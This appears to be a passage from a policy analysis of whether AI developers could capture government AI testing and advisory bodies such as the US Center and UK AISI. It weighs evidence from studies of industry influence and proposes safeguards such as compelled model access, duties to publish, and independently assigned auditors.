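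A testing laboratory has no power to fix prices or keep rivals out, but it could help an industry against substitutes. Nearly all of the Center's published evaluations are of Chinese models, which compete with American developers' products. Someone reasoning as Stigler did might conclude that the Center works for the American developers.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, argue that an industry's benefiting from a policy does not prove capture, because the benefit may be a coincidence or the policy may also serve the public. They define capture as a consistent shift of regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's interest, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone alleging capture should therefore say what the public interest is, and show that policy moved away from it and that the industry deliberately caused an appreciable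 part of the move.

Carpenter and Moss's best example of weak evidence for capture is an 1892 letter that scholars have quoted ever since as proof. In it, Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, because the commission would come to see things as the railways did. Carpenter and Moss reply that the letter shows only what one man with a stake in the matter expected.

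By their standard, the Center's focus on Chinese models does not prove capture either. Commerce Secretary Lutnick told the Center to pay more attention to foreign models. National security is a plausible reason for that instruction, and the public record contains no sign that developers asked for it.

Measuring the public interest is harder. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, that one way is to check whether policy has drifted from the statutes Congress has passed. That could work for NAIAC, which has a founding statute. The Center has none, so a critic would have to compare its work with instructions that each Commerce Secretary can rewrite.

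Other scholars think capture can happen without anyone intending it. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) describes how companies can gain control of a decision by sending officials more technical material than the officials can process. Groups with less money give up trying to follow, and the officials hear mostly from one side. This can happen even when the officials are determined to resist and the companies are not trying to manipulate them.

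In his work on cultural capture, the legal scholar James Kwak argues that regulators are more likely to adopt the views of people they see as part of their own group, consider higher in status, or know socially (ProMarket). In *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, Kwak (2016) concedes that this is hard to prove because every regulatory decision has many causes.

Carpenter and Moss's strict test is the right one for accusing an existing body of capture, since careless accusations often lead to calls to abolish it. The test is less useful for designing a new body, because a tester might soften a report to stay on good terms with a developer that never asked it to, and that would not be capture by their definition.

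### How much influence do developers have?

Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), interviewed policy experts about this in 17 sessions in January and February 2024. They contacted nobody who was then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The interviewees named these routes most often:

| Route of influence | Interviews that raised it, out of 17 |
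|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, such as which risks officials discuss | 15 |
| Lobbying and other direct advocacy | 13 |
| Funding and shaping academic research | 10 |
| Withholding or selecting information | 9 |
| Status, as with officials who defer to technology executives | 7 |
| Influence on the media | 7 |

Most interviewees did not think that developers had captured American AI policy. They mainly feared weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using rules to hold back competitors. Carpenter and Moss call the weakening of regulation corrosive capture, which is nearly the opposite of the capture Stigler described. No interviewee thought companies were trying to shape the structure of the bodies that govern AI, but the US AI Safety Institute was then only a few months old.

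Birhane, Angius and colleagues, in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), looked for 27 mechanisms of capture in 100 news articles and counted 249 instances. The results depended heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles that came from the researchers' own collection on capture, but in only 3% of the 75 Reuters articles found by a systematic search. Two people read each article. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35, and they settled their differences by discussion. The mechanisms include hyping technology and breaking existing laws, which Carpenter and Moss would not count as capture unless they shifted policy. Birhane and colleagues say that they did not try to measure how much capture occurs.

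Both studies are about AI policy in general. The evidence on bodies that advise on AI or test it is thinner and differs by channel.

### Seats on committees

About half of NAIAC's members in May 2024 came from industry. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia joined an AI safety board that the Department of Homeland Security set up the same year. Wei and colleagues cite that board when they warn that too many industry seats on advisory councils could enable capture. Who sits on advisory councils still matters in 2026 because, according to ABC News, President Trump has commissioned a report on AI's risks from his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology.

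Seats on the committees give developers an opportunity to capture them, but the committees' recommendations are better evidence of whether that happened. In 2023 NAIAC called for a well-funded institute that did not depend on companies' voluntary help, which a captured committee would be unlikely to do. But OpenAI has also asked for more support for the Center, so developers may be happy with a well-funded tester as long as it cannot regulate them.

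### Control of access

Developers decide which unreleased models the Center and UK AISI may test. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without a British test and, whatever the reason, this showed UK AISI that it could suddenly lose access.

The episode does not seem to have silenced the institute. Its letter to the Prime Minister in November was frank about the weakness of current safety methods. But outsiders cannot see what testers leave out to avoid trouble, so a few blunt reports are only modest evidence of independence.

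### Dependence on developers' information

Von Knebel argues in *Bridging the Expertise Gap* that capture is easier because governments know much less about AI models than developers do. Interviewees told Wei and colleagues that OpenAI had disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, and that companies said little about what was in their training data. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) adds that rapid innovation and the concentration of resources in a few companies increase the danger of capture.

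Published research only partly fills the gap. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that the companies facing regulation do much of the research themselves and are closely involved in the rest. It compares calls to wait for more evidence with the delaying tactics of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested part of this idea using 2,664 comments that people and organisations had sent to ten federal agencies on 40 proposed AI rules and requests for information. The total excludes very short submissions and mass mailings. Software extracted the citations from the comments, and when the researchers compared a sample with their own reading, about four in five of the extracted citations were correct.

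Comments from universities, governments, trade associations and civil society groups contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as company comments of the same length, which suggests that companies were not flooding officials with technical evidence. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as companies did. Companies did not cite their own work unusually often, but 64% of the research they cited from their own staff had not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 39% for universities.

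Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that public comments alone lead to information capture. This conclusion is fair but narrow, because Wagner was also worried about phone calls, private meetings and repeated letters, which leave few citations to count. Companies wrote more of the comments than any other group, and Tran and colleagues note that the industry has a large advantage in lobbying, congressional testimony and the media.

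A testing body gets much of its information privately from the model's developer. If the developer says the model no longer has a dangerous ability, the testers can check, which an advisory committee generally cannot do.

### Staff who move between the two

Birhane and colleagues found ten cases, in the articles they studied, of people moving between public office and AI companies: six in the United States, three in Britain and one in France. In four of the cases, the officials still owned part of a company while in office. The French case is Cédric O, a former minister for digital affairs who became an adviser to and shareholder in the AI company Mistral. Wei and colleagues report that he then lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company from requirements.

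These were mostly prominent politicians and officials, not laboratory scientists. Most people who have moved between developers and testing bodies have gone from the companies into government. Recruits such as Paul Christiano at the Center may see some problems as their former colleagues do, but they also know how a developer could make a model look safer than it is.

Staff who hope to work for a developer later have a clearer reason to treat it leniently. The people Wei and colleagues interviewed disagreed about how serious this problem was, but several expected it to get worse once the government was enforcing AI rules. One compared AI to nuclear power in the 1950s, when most experts had ties to the industry.

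### Money

Governments pay for the Center and UK AISI, so developers cannot threaten to cut their budgets. The risk is greater where public money runs short. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees said that some government roles had no funding or needed outside funding, and that companies could help provide it. A former congressional staff member thought that extra technical staff sometimes made congressional offices less likely to support the strictest regulation. The cause could be capture or a better understanding of the subject.

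Private auditors face a more direct conflict of interest. Under the FRONTIER Act, large developers would hire and pay the firms that audit them, so a firm that wants the contract again next year would have a reason to be lenient.

### Control of publication

The bill that would put the Center into law protects information that developers have not agreed to release, so a company might be able to block the most important findings about an unreleased model.

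The pause in the Center's reports in 2026 came from officials, and no published document shows that a developer asked for it.

### Capture, political control and ordinary expertise

A politician who silences a testing body may help the industry, hurt it or do neither. Several events from 2026 are better described in other ways, though they resemble capture.

| Event | Who decided | Best description on the public evidence |
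|---|---|---|
| The Center paused its public reports | Government officials | Political control |
| The Center lost its new director, a former Anthropic researcher, within days | The White House, according to press reports | Political control, and a setback for anyone hoping for a friend in the job |
| Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without a British test | Anthropic, perhaps at the White House's request | Control of access |
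| Former OpenAI and Google DeepMind researchers directed tests at UK AISI | UK AISI | Expertise |

Political control and capture can also combine, because developers that cannot influence the testers may lobby the politicians above them. Wei and colleagues cite figures showing that companies and other industry groups hired 85% of the lobbyists who worked on AI in Washington in 2023. Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture covers this route because it includes regulation "in law or application", but an investigator would need evidence of what companies asked for and what the politicians then did to show capture.

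Expertise is harder to separate from capture because the same person can both inform officials and promote a company's interests. A former congressional staff member told Wei and colleagues that a cryptocurrency exchange sent former officials who had worked on cybercrime to a hearing, where they mixed helpful information with points that suited the company. A useful check is whether officials can test the advice against another source and whether they sometimes reject it.

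### Does owning a laboratory make capture less likely?

A testing laboratory makes the government less dependent on what developers say. When UK AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview could take over a simulated company network, ministers did not have to rely on Anthropic's account of the model or on a rival's. For this reason, Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise in government and other public institutions, for example by fully funding NIST.

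But a laboratory also needs models to test. If developers deny it access to new ones, it cannot do the work that justifies its budget, so its managers have a strong reason to stay on good terms with developers. A committee of professors has less reason to soften a harsh report because it can do its work without that access.

The strength of this reason depends on the model. Anyone can download Kimi K3 and test it as much as their computing power allows, so Moonshot has no leverage over its testers. Testers can pay to use a closed American model once it is on sale, but they need the developer's help to test it before release or with its safeguards removed. The Center is therefore more independent when it tests downloadable Chinese models than when it tests the most capable American ones.

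On balance, a laboratory probably makes capture less likely, even when access is voluntary. Journalists and ministers can notice when a developer refuses to let testers in, but they may never find out that it withheld information. The Mythos 5.1 release made the news, and the British government successfully lobbied to restore its institute's access. The remaining danger is that testers censor themselves before any developer refuses them access.

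### Which safeguards would help?

US law already requires a balance of views on most advisory committees. Limiting industry seats is the most obvious safeguard against capture, but it is not enough. The NACA's first members included no manufacturers, and in Roland's judgement industry still came to dominate it.

An advisory body also has good reason to include people from industry. Wei and colleagues call some industry participation both inevitable and desirable, because companies can tell officials how systems work. Developers' staff know which tests are out of date and which results depend on a quirk of the software. If excluded, they could still lobby in private, whereas most federal advisory committees have to meet in public. Other groups have interests at stake too. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that capture by developers is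 far from the only danger for a central regulator, and lists education, healthcare, law, finance and the media among the fields where AI may threaten incomes. A sensible compromise is to give developers' staff a minority of seats on an advisory committee and no say in which models the laboratory tests or what it publishes.

Disclosing meetings, shareholdings and past employers costs little, but most of the people Wei and colleagues interviewed doubted that it would be enough. One said that government ethics offices knew too little about AI jobs to judge conflicts of interest well. Limits on taking a job with a developer after leaving government would go further, but they could put off the experts a laboratory most needs. Wagner adds that open-government laws can favour those who can afford to produce and read the most paperwork. She suggests appointing advocates for groups that cannot afford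 to take part, and letting officials develop some proposals away from interested parties.

Fixed funding over several years would protect a laboratory mainly from politicians, but it would also help the laboratory refuse free staff or computing from developers.

A duty to publish its reports would protect the laboratory from both politicians and developers. The law could allow the laboratory to leave out details that would help an attacker but require it to say which models it had tested and when. Readers would then know if a report was missing. But developers who take part voluntarily might share less.

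Compelled access would remove that difficulty and the developers' power to punish a critical laboratory. The European Commission can compel access, but the Center cannot. Developers could still cooperate as little as possible, and one of Wei and colleagues' interviewees warned of "stonewalling or slow-walking" when officials ask questions. But a laboratory with a legal right to the model would be in a much stronger position to complain.

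Several evaluators are harder to capture than one, because a lenient report stands out beside a tougher one. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) proposes that governments license private regulators and oversee perhaps five or ten of them instead of, say, 1,000 companies. It acknowledges that these regulators might help AI companies cheat, because the companies would be their customers. The Center and UK AISI don't sell their services to AI companies, and they sometimes test the same model, but they need consent from many of the same developers.

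The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a federal clearinghouse to reduce AI auditors' dependence on the developers they audit. The proposal is modeled partly on company accounting, in which private auditors answer to an independent board under government oversight. The clearinghouse would accredit auditors against minimum standards, and developers that opted in would pay fees to finance the system. The clearinghouse would also assign auditors to developers, so an auditor could not win its next contract by being lenient.

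Garcia and Siegel Singh's worry that the courts have weakened the independence of federal agencies also applies to the clearinghouse, which would be a federal body. A President who could pressure the Center could also pressure the people who accredit and assign auditors. The proposal guards better against developers' influence, but only while they take part, and a developer that disliked its auditor could stop paying. A law that required audits, as Illinois's will, would solve much of the problem if it also stopped developers from choosing their auditors.
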